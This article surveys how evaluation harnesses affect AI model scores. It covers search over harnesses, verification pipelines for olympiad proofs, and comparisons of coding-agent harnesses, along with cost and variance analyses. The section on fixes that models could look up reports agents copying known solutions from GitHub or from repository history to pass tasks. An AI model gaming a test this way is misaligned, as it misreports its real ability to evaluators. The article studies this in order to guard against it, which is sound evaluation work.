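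Suppose a search tries 50 harnesses that are all equally good, and that the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal. On average, the highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore look about 5 points better than it is (2.25 × 2.2), even though the search has improved nothing. The same calculation for other cases gives:

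| Harnesses tried | 3 runs per problem | 10 runs per problem | 60 runs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 50 | 5.0 points | 2.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |

A longer search makes its winner look better even if it finds nothing new. The five-point prediction also fits the experiment fairly well, since the designed harnesses lost at least five points more than the votes did.

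Real harnesses differ in quality, which makes the effect smaller. If their true scores also had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the winner of 50 would score about seven points above the average harness, and half of that lead would be real. But an evolutionary search builds on its early winners, so it may use much of its budget on variations of a harness that was only lucky.

Running every candidate many times would solve the problem but would take a lot of compute. Gideoni and colleagues propose giving all the candidates a short test and only the best fifth a longer one. For 50 harnesses, a short test of 90 attempts each takes 4,500 attempts, and a longer test of 300 attempts each for the best ten takes another 3,000. The total of 7,500 is half the 15,000 attempts needed to give all 50 the longer test. The winner's score in the second round will still be slightly too high, so a fair final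 score requires new runs.

Using this procedure and a selection rule that favours harnesses likely to win any single run, the random search found a harness that beat all earlier winners on AIME 2025. That harness did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes only a few lines of code and makes ten calls, the number the search allowed.

Scores were less noisy on a set of ten difficult optimisation problems, but the random search still beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them. The prompt can matter more than the search. When ShinkaEvolve had to pack circles into a square, it found its best arrangement in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. A comparison that gives only one system such hints would attribute the benefit of human knowledge to that system's search.

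### Checking and revising olympiad proofs

Organising a model's calls helps much more on olympiad proofs. Each of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is worth seven points and requires a full proof. Two correct proofs rarely match word for word, so a harness can't just count votes. But because a proof includes its reasoning, a checker can identify the step that fails, and the model can then try to repair it.

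Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a harness that uses no tools or web search. The model writes a proof and then tries to improve it. In a separate call, the same model acts as a verifier and lists errors and gaps, and an optional further call removes mistaken objections. The model then revises the proof, and the verifier checks it again. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and it gives up on an attempt if serious faults keep coming back.

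The harness solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The paper gives this as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. It cites baseline scores from MathArena of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% for the same three models, and *MathArena* (2025) also reports that models scored below 40% on IMO 2025. The baselines are shares of the available points, and five complete proofs would earn 35 of 42 points, which is also 83.3%.

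In the baseline, the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising one for human graders. The harness beat a method that already used a lot of extra computation, which is more impressive than beating a single attempt.

Huang and Yang overstate their result when they say that the comparison isolates the contribution of their harness. They repeated the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem and did not give the baseline the same amount of computation. Their prompts also put much more stress on rigour. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Each revision let it continue from the earlier work with a new allowance, whereas each of the 32 baseline attempts started from scratch under the same limit. A model with a much higher limit might have achieved part of the gain in one long response.

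An independent test makes it unlikely that the gain came from tuning the harness to the IMO problems. MathArena ran the harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. The model scored 94.5% with the harness and 57.7% without it, which would have ranked third and 92nd among the 434 human participants. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking rather than extra computation.

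The models may already have had most of the ability they needed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that on the USAMO, another olympiad, models such as o3-mini seemed to have much of what they needed to solve problems they had failed, and that small improvements could probably have let them succeed. A harness that lets a model review its work and reason at greater length could be one such improvement.

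### A larger pipeline at the 2026 Olympiad

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system that scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one more than a gold medal required. The system uses no tools and combines three versions of NVIDIA's open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of which the researchers trained further on proofs.

The three versions together first write 384 proofs of each problem. The two specially trained versions then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 judgements. If no proof passes, the system sends up to 16 of the best ones back to all three versions with the criticisms attached, and collects 192 revised proofs. It can run up to eight rounds in total. The system chooses between the finalists using 48 separate judgements of each.

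Revision played a small but probably decisive part in the contest. Three of the four proofs that earned full marks came from the first round, before any revision. The fourth, for Problem 2, needed revision, and without its seven points the total could have dropped to 23.

Experiments on 30 practice problems, worth 210 points in all, give more evidence of what revision adds. When the best single version of the model made 128 attempts per problem, the top-ranked proofs from the first round earned 135 points. Doubling the attempts to 256 raised the score only to 139. A search using the same version, with up to eight rounds of checking and revision, earned 180.

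The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts and the number of judgements differed, and eight rounds can use eight times as many attempts. But if every doubling added four points, even 1,024 first-round attempts would score only about 147. This is fairly good evidence that revision improves the score more than extra attempts alone would.

Mixing models also helped at equal computation. Moshkov and colleagues replaced the second 128 attempts with 64 from another version of Nemotron that writes longer proofs. Both setups used about 1.6 billion tokens, but the mixed one scored 159 instead of 139. This gain can't be attributed entirely to the harness, because the second version had to be trained. More elaborate ways of choosing and combining proofs sometimes sped up the early rounds but did not improve the final result.

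The checker is the method's weak point. A jury of three models from other developers (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded the 25 practice proofs that the system had accepted and gave 23 of them full marks. One got zero because a central step was invalid, although all three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks eight times out of eight. In a sample that included many difficult cases, the strict rule also rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury marked correct.

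At the IMO, the system's own checker and the jury both estimated a score of about 32, two points above the official result, because they gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6. The practice scores come from the same jury, so they may also be somewhat too high.

The contest run used 2.3 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems. The accepted proof of Problem 1 was ready after 5.6 million tokens. For Problem 6, the system used another 610 million tokens after the deadline and found a proof that human mathematicians unofficially gave four points instead of one. All these experiments start from at least 64 attempts per problem, so they don't show how much the full system gains over a single response from the model.

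### Newer models and proof checking

Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 at IMO 2025, equivalent to five complete proofs. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 points in 2026. These scores match or exceed those of Huang and Yang's harness, but a score alone doesn't show whether a model wrote each proof in one response or a system selected it from thousands.

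Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, who run MathArena, provide better evidence about recent models in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). They have retired all their competition tests, including the olympiad proofs, because of high scores and possible contamination. Their current tests use research mathematics, and each model works in its ordinary coding harness, without internet access, rather than in a pipeline built for proofs.

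One of these tests asks a model to prove a false statement. GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses to the August 2026 edition. It recognised the statement as false in 77 responses and reported that it couldn't prove it in the other 91. On research questions with a definite answer, it presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses.

A verifier in a harness like Huang and Yang's has to catch false proofs and help the model find correct ones. GPT-6 Astra seems to need much less help with false proofs than earlier models did, at least on problems of this kind. These results don't test whether outside criticism would still help it find proofs that it can't find alone. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the choice among harnesses has little effect on overall performance on research questions with a definite answer.

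## Comparisons of harnesses on coding tasks

Coding experiments nearly always compare one harness with another. When both use the same model, the published score gaps range from zero to more than 50 points. Some of the largest gaps arise because one harness failed to deliver the model's work or stopped it early, but others have no such explanation.

### Large gaps on SWE-bench

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness of Scale Labs' leaderboard and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes both figures from another leaderboard, Morph's. If each score covers the 731 public tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the 9.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Different limits could explain some of the gap, because Scale Labs stopped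 some models after 50 turns or at a cost cap, and Claude Code may have let Opus work longer.

Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are maximums, so a typical switch would change the score less. Epoch AI considers the harness the biggest single influence on overall performance.

Zhang and colleagues list more cases. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in the harness of its developer, xAI. On 50 tasks from the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a generalist harness, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively. Zhang and colleagues argue from such cases that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. But striking cases are weak evidence about the usual effect, since people have little reason to publicise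 a harness change that made no difference.

### When the model's work doesn't arrive

The largest gap comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw on 350 real bug reports and feature requests in eight programming languages. These assistants need an adapter, the code that connects a harness to a test. With a bare adapter, the model had to write its change as a patch, a text format that gives the lines to remove and add and their positions in the file. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the testing software generated the patch from the edited files.

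The model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw scored 19.3% with the bare adapter and 71.2% with the full one, each averaged over three runs. Most of the difference came from patches that would not apply to the repository, for instance because a line number was wrong, rather than from finding the right fix. Such patches made up 69.1% of the total with the bare adapter and fewer than 1.5% with the full one.

The bare adapter produced a usable patch for 30.9% of the tasks and a correct one for 19.3%, so about 62% of the usable patches were correct. If the unusable patches had contained equally good fixes, the score would have been about 62%, and formatting would account for some 43 of the 52 points. This rough estimate could be too high, because the usable patches may have come from easier tasks.

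The programming interface through which a harness calls the model can introduce less obvious faults. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from calling its models through its newer interface. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between two interfaces on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user. An evaluator who chose the wrong interface for one harness could easily mistake the lower score for a weakness in the harness's design.

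### When the model runs out of room

A harness can also fail by letting the context window fill up. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of a harness called Yuj. The plain one sent the model the whole conversation at every step and stopped when the conversation no longer fit in the window. Once the prompt filled half the window, the managed one kept the four newest tool results in full and shortened the others, cutting older results more. It also warned the model when it kept repeating a failing command, and corrected some predictable mistakes in commands.

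The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the tasks were 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Context window in tokens | Solved, plain | Solved, managed | Only plain solved | Only managed solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

Managing the context added 17 points in the smallest window and nothing in the largest, where fewer than 1% of the runs filled the window. The pattern was similar on 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks that require a lot of reading. With context management, the number solved rose from 31 to 72 in a window of 49,152 tokens and fell from 101 to 99 in the largest. Three other models also solved 9, 22 and 31 more of the 169 tasks in the smallest window when the context was managed.

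Lewis ran each configuration only once per task, but a split of 34 to 5 is far too uneven to be luck. The managed harness helped by letting the model keep working, whereas the plain runs often ended when the context window filled. This is the main reason the managed runs took about twice as many turns (6,517 against 3,280) and sent the model about twice as many prompt tokens, so the harness did not make the model more efficient.

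A window of 20,480 tokens is also very small for a coding agent. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions at about 16,600 tokens, which would leave less than a fifth of this window for the task. Lewis's result is good evidence that context management matters when the window is small, but we can infer little from it about a model with a window ten times as large, unless the task is long enough to fill that too.

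### Developers' harnesses against general ones

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into fitting Claude Code and Codex to their own models. METR, a research organisation, tested whether this gives them an advantage over general harnesses by measuring each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, where separate calls suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before the harness carries one out.

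METR then resampled its results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. These percentages don't measure the size of the difference, so either side could still have a moderate advantage.

METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million to check whether it had run short, but the result barely changed. The transcripts suggest that Claude Code and Codex were handicapped by being designed to work with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. According to *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), Codex ends a run when the model replies without calling a tool, while SWE-agent requires the model to submit its work explicitly.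 A model that stops to ask a question in Codex could therefore lose the chance to finish.

The comparison was also slightly unfavourable to the products because each was tested against the METR harness that seemed to work better with its model. Preliminary measurements suggested that, of METR's two harnesses, ReAct was better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe was better for GPT-5. METR also used GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI had trained specially for Codex.

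In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models and private tasks, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Arjmandi ran Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and also ran both in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from any developer. Each pairing of model and harness attempted 80 tasks twice.

| Model | Developer's harness | Neutral harness | Difference in points | 95% range |
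|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

The averages are close, but the ranges are wide enough that the developer's harness could be about seven points better with either model. The marking rule also affects the scores more than the choice of harness does. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and marked the code as it stood. The neutral harness ran out of time in 32 of its 160 Opus runs, and 11 of those had already produced a correct fix. The developer's harness ran out of time once. If unfinished runs had counted as failures, as an early plan for the study proposed, Opus would have scored about 43% in the neutral harness, and the developer's harness would have led by 5.6 points. With GPT-5.5, it would have led by 3.1 points.

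An average near zero can also hide opposite effects. With Opus, the developer's harness scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming-contest problems, a lead of only four or five problems. The contrast between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results. GPT-5.5 solved all 19 contest problems in both harnesses, so its results can't confirm the pattern.

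### Changing the harness or repeating the run

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool is a command line. They then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that the other studies lack. If two runs in the same harness differ as much as two runs in different harnesses, the harness is probably not the cause of the difference.

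One comparison of three harnesses divided SWE-bench Verified into 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour and 445 easier ones. On the hard tasks, repeating a run changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. A model also edited much the same files in all three harnesses. Two of its runs in different harnesses had almost exactly as many edited files in common as two runs in the same harness.

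These figures give a way to judge other studies. If two runs disagree on a share d of n tasks, and neither harness is better, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

sqrt(d/n).

If two equally good harnesses get different results on 13% of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 5.4 points on 45 tasks, 5.1 points on 50 and 1.7 points on 445. On a set of 50 tasks, they would quite often finish eight points apart.

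In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. For the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points. The numbers of solved tasks they list elsewhere don't quite match these rates and would make the largest gap 10 points. Either way, the results are compatible with no difference between harnesses and with a fairly large one.

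The 445 easier tasks give much more precise results. Where the table has two scores, Liu and Han ran the combination twice.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

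Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% range from −0.9 to +1.2. This is the best evidence that a simple harness can match an elaborate one, because the range excludes even a two-point average advantage. For single models, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses are almost certainly smaller than five points, but the other four could be larger.

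Results from a single run can be misleading, as with DeepSeek. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant by the usual test. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Two differences between harnesses are harder to dismiss. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. It solved 27 tasks in both OpenCode runs, compared with 21 and 20 in the mini-SWE-agent runs. This second gap is probably an overestimate because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on that set, and it shrank to under two points on the easier tasks. Still,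 one model did better in OpenCode and another did worse, which would be surprising if OpenCode had the same effect on every model.

Individual features of a harness seem to matter little for a strong model. In separate tests, Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, and used a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. With only 45 tasks, the tests could miss a loss of several points, but not the loss of most of the model's ability.

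### General-purpose assistants on repository tasks

The gaps are much larger in AlphaDiana, where no other harness beat the reference harness on coding. Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-27B solved 35 of 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks in the reference harness, terminus-2, compared with 26 in OpenClaw and 13 each in ZeroClaw and OpenCode.

On the 88 tasks with results for both harnesses, OpenClaw solved seven that terminus-2 missed and missed 16 that terminus-2 solved. McNemar's test gives p = 0.09, so this difference could be luck. The 22-task gap to ZeroClaw and OpenCode is very unlikely to be luck, because p would be below 0.003 even if the harnesses had solved entirely different tasks.

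OpenCode's poor result here is odd given how well it did with DeepSeek in Liu and Han's study, but the model, the test and the version of OpenCode all differ. AlphaDiana also counts crashes as failures, so the 13 may reflect how OpenCode runs in that test environment as much as how it organises a model's work.

Zheng and colleagues tested such assistants more fairly, because they gave every harness a full adapter, the same time limit and three runs on all 350 tasks. They tested six existing harnesses with three models.

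| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

The best and worst harnesses are at least 10 points apart with each model, and 24.3 points apart with Qwen. Much of the difference is due to GenericAgent. Without it, the gaps are 4.4 points for GLM, 10.3 for Qwen and 5.6 for DeepSeek, which is closer to what Liu and Han found.

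Unlike in Liu and Han's study, one harness led with every model. Hermes Agent beat OpenClaw by 1.9 points each time. If repeated runs disagreed on 13% of these tasks too, the average lead over the three models would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the advantage is probably real, if small. (Picking out the winner afterwards exaggerates it a little.)

An automated search rewrote GenericAgent to produce a seventh harness, Meta-Harness, which scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than the original. However, the search used results from the same 350 tasks, so some of the improvement may be fitted to them, as with the winning harnesses that did worse on a new AIME. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as fair.

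### Do faults explain the large gaps?

These results suggest that competent harnesses score about the same, and that large gaps arise when one harness is faulty or unsuitable. Testing this explanation requires evidence of a fault other than the low score, because if a low score were enough to count a harness as faulty, no result could contradict the explanation.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Evidence of a fault on the weaker side |
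|---|---|---|
| Full and bare adapter, GLM 5.1 (Zheng and colleagues) | 51.9 | 69% of patches unusable |
| terminus-2 and OpenCode, Qwen3.5-27B (Zhou and colleagues) | 24.7 | None identified |
| Hermes Agent and GenericAgent, Qwen 3.6-flash (Zheng and colleagues) | 24.3 | None identified |
| Managed and plain context, smallest window (Lewis) | 17.2 | Runs ended when the window filled |
| OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard tasks (Liu and Han) | 14 | None identified |
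| Claude Code and Scale Labs' harness, Opus 4.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 9.5 | Possibly a tighter limit |
| mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B (Liu and Han) | 9.2 | 34 runs ended by a cut-off response |
| Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, average of four models (Liu and Han) | 0.2 | None |

The explanation works well for the bare adapter and for Lewis's smallest window, where the fault is visible and fixing it closes the gap. It works less well for Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, which doesn't ask a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. This ended 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. But when Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated 73 of the affected tasks twice, the number of correct runs rose only from 86 to 99 out of 146. That is six or seven more tasks per repetition, or 1.5 percentage points over all 445 tasks. The increase could be luck (p = 0.076), and most of the deficit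 remains unexplained.

GenericAgent's lower score doesn't necessarily mean it was broken. It submitted its work through the same full adapter as the other harnesses and could solve most tasks with two of the three models. Its designers wanted it to use few tokens, and with GLM the whole test cost $86, against $338 for OpenClaw. Giving the model less to read could reasonably lower a harness's score. If that explains the result, competent harnesses can differ by 10 points or more because they trade accuracy against cost differently.

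A simpler harness is not necessarily worse. Mini-SWE-agent has one tool and no way of compressing the conversation, yet it did about as well as Claude Code on average. ReAct also matched Claude Code in METR's test. Zhang and colleagues list a case from the company Vercel in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its tools were cut from 15 to two. Mini-SWE-agent's lack of compression can cause problems. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 runs on the hard tasks overflowed the context window, compared with at most one in each of the other two harnesses. But those harnesses mostly failed those tasks as well, so the overflow made little difference to the results.

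The results for Opus 4.5 are the hardest to reconcile, because Claude Code appears to add 9.5 points in Scale Labs' comparison and nothing in METR's. METR gave its simple harness a budget of 8 million tokens per task, so a strict limit in Scale Labs' harness would explain the discrepancy. The difference in tasks might also explain it. Running Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro in both Claude Code and Scale Labs' harness, with the same generous limits, would show which explanation is right.

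Overall, the evidence supports a weaker version of the explanation. Faults account for the most extreme gap and for a large one under tight conditions. Most differences between working harnesses are around five points or less, though larger ones occasionally appear, depending on the model. The studies by METR, Arjmandi, and Vats and Golev found small differences, but they add less support than their headlines suggest because none could have reliably detected a five-point effect.

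### Fixes that the model could look up

As on HLE, a harness may seem to help because it lets the model copy the answer. The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are on the web, and when Liu and Han let their agents use the internet in early runs, the agents fetched the fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model.

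Zheng and colleagues found that the test environments for languages other than Python still contained the project's later history, including the correct fix. Even without internet access, a model could search this history for the number of the relevant change and read the solution. They tested eight models in OpenClaw on 300 tasks before and after removing the later history.

No model scored higher after the clean-up. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. With one run in each condition, chance could explain a two-point difference but not an eight-point one. Opus may have lost the most because it was better at finding the fix or searched the history more often.

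These eight points are almost as large as the 9.5-point gap between Claude Code and Scale Labs' harness on SWE-bench Pro, where some models have also copied fixes. Copying can explain a gap between harnesses only if one of them makes it easier or more likely, for instance by encouraging the model to explore the repository for longer. The published scores don't show whether that happened with Opus 4.5.

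Several of the smaller gaps come from studies with better protection against false gains. Arjmandi used private repositories, Liu and Han cut off the network, and METR scanned its runs for cheating and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. Careful studies may find smaller effects partly because of this protection. But they also tend to use harnesses that work properly, which could also explain the smaller effects, and the comparison can't separate the two reasons.

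### Tokens and cost

Harnesses with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev report that, with both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1,148,000 tokens per solved task and Goose used about 28,000.

Goose's token totals are hard to believe. At a 48% pass rate, 28,000 tokens per solved task is about 13,500 per attempt. Attempts averaged 18 turns, which leaves 750 tokens per turn for the instructions, the conversation so far and the model's reply. The fixed instructions of mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness in Liu and Han's study, alone take up about 800 tokens. Harnesses normally resend their instructions and the growing conversation every turn, so Goose's figure looks more like the size of one late call than the sum of all 18. Vats and Golev say differences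 in token accounting may contribute to the gap. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands come from the same kind of record and differ far less. OpenCode used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands.

The first version of Arjmandi's study contained such an error. Some systems include stored text, which the provider has already processed and charges less for, in their count of input tokens, and others report it separately. Arjmandi's software added it to the count in both cases, so a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them read from or written to storage, was recorded as having 1,950. As a result, the paper reported that the neutral harness cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own. The corrected figure is 1.3 to 1.6 times, and 1.2 times for GPT-5.5. The corrected figure for Opus is still uncertain because 58 runs have no usage record. Depending on which harness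 the missing spending belongs to, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens and the developer's list prices. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. With that model, Claude Code solved 41 tasks in 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that chance could easily explain. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

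A harness with short instructions can still use the most tokens. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because it took more steps, averaging 141 per task compared with 104 for Claude Code.

Spending more sometimes brings a higher score. On Zheng and colleagues' 350 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 250 in GenericAgent for $12 and 286 in Hermes Agent for $36. Each additional solved task cost about 67 cents, compared with about five cents for each task solved in GenericAgent. But newer and heavier versions of a harness don't necessarily bring such a gain. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which one harness's token use nearly doubled over 35 successive releases without a significant improvement in its score.

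### Coding tasks that fit in one prompt

None of these experiments includes a model without a harness, but some coding tasks don't require one. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, built three such tests from Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model had to write a missing function, finish a half-written one, or repair a broken one after reading the file and the error message. It answered in a single response, without tools.

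Qwen2.5-Coder-32B repaired 47.4% of the broken functions when the prompt contained the right file and only one function in it was broken, but it scored only 7.0% on SWE-bench in a harness. On SWE-bench the model also has to search a whole repository and understand a loosely written report, so the lower score doesn't mean the harness made it worse at coding. The contrast does suggest that a model can write reasonable code and still be very poor at these other steps.

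Shibaev and colleagues also tested four versions of this model that other groups had trained on recordings of agents resolving software issues. The training raised the SWE-bench score to between 34.4% and 40.2%. In the repair test without a harness, all four versions scored 5.6 to 33.4 points lower than the original model. The version with the largest loss sometimes failed to follow the instructions. All four did slightly better than the original at writing missing functions, by 2.5 to 4.7 points.

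Training a model to work in a harness, like training it to use Python, can therefore make the harness look more valuable. The effect can be specific to one harness. Liu and Han cite experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. A large gap between two harnesses may reflect which one the model was trained on, and a different model could show the opposite result.

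## Statistical analyses that divide scores between model and harness

Several research groups have pooled thousands of runs, by many models in many harnesses, and calculated how much models and harnesses each contribute to the variation in scores. A comparison of two harnesses, by contrast, shows only how much one switch changed one model's score. Some groups found that harnesses matter more than models, and others found that harnesses hardly matter. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses they sampled and what they held constant.

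### Model effects, harness effects and interactions

The usual method writes the score of a model in a harness as a sum:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise.

The model effect is a model's mean score across all harnesses minus the overall average. The harness effect is a harness's mean score across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a model-harness pair's mean score after subtracting the overall average and both effects, so it is positive when the model and harness work unusually well together. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

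Suppose two models each work in two harnesses.

| | Plain harness | Better harness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Mean | 45% | 65% | 55% |

Model A scores 40% in the plain harness and 50% in the better one, while model B scores 50% and 80%. Switching from A in the plain harness to B in the better one therefore adds 40 points. If we change the harness first, it adds 10 points and the model adds 30, so the harness accounts for a quarter of the gain. If we change the model first, the harness adds 30 points and accounts for three quarters. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the better harness helps B more than A. Without this interaction, B would score 60% in the better harness, and the harness would add 10 points in either order.

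Dividing the variance avoids having to choose a baseline. The variance of each set of effects is the average of their squares. Here the model and harness effects are each plus or minus 10 points, and the interactions are plus or minus 5. The variances are therefore 100, 100 and 25, so the model and the harness each account for 44% of the total and the interaction for 11%.

These shares depend heavily on which models are in the table. Adding a weak model C that scores 10% and 20% raises the model's share to 82% and cuts the harness's share to 14%. The better harness still adds the same amount to A's and B's scores.

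Whether model and harness appear to interact also depends on the scale. A harness that quadruples the odds of success raises a score of 50% to 80%, but a score of 80% only to 94%. Its effect varies with the starting score in percentage points but not in odds, so several of these analyses use the logarithm of the odds.

### A complete grid of models and harnesses

Scores are easiest to divide between model and harness when every model runs in every harness equally often. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient records and resolving insurance denials in a browser. Each combination of model, harness and task was run three times, making 8,025 attempts in total.

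Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and noise for 18%. Some of the measured interaction is probably also noise, since an average of three runs still contains some luck. Noise of this size would produce an apparent interaction of about 6%, half the reported figure, even if no model suited one harness better than another.

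The shares also varied with the task. On questions about long patient records, the harness accounted for 25% and the interaction for another 15%. On multi-step data workflows, where success was rare, noise accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%. Changing the model moved scores on the patient-record questions more than changing the harness did when all five models were included, but less when only the three models in the paper's main results were.

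Harnesses differed mainly in how often the model delivered an answer. For the calculation and patient-record tasks, Wang and colleagues separately compared scores on questions that a model had answered in every harness. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, these scores differed between harnesses by only 2 to 6 points, while answer rates differed by up to 54 points. With one Qwen model, ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. Some of the largest gaps on coding tasks had a similar cause.

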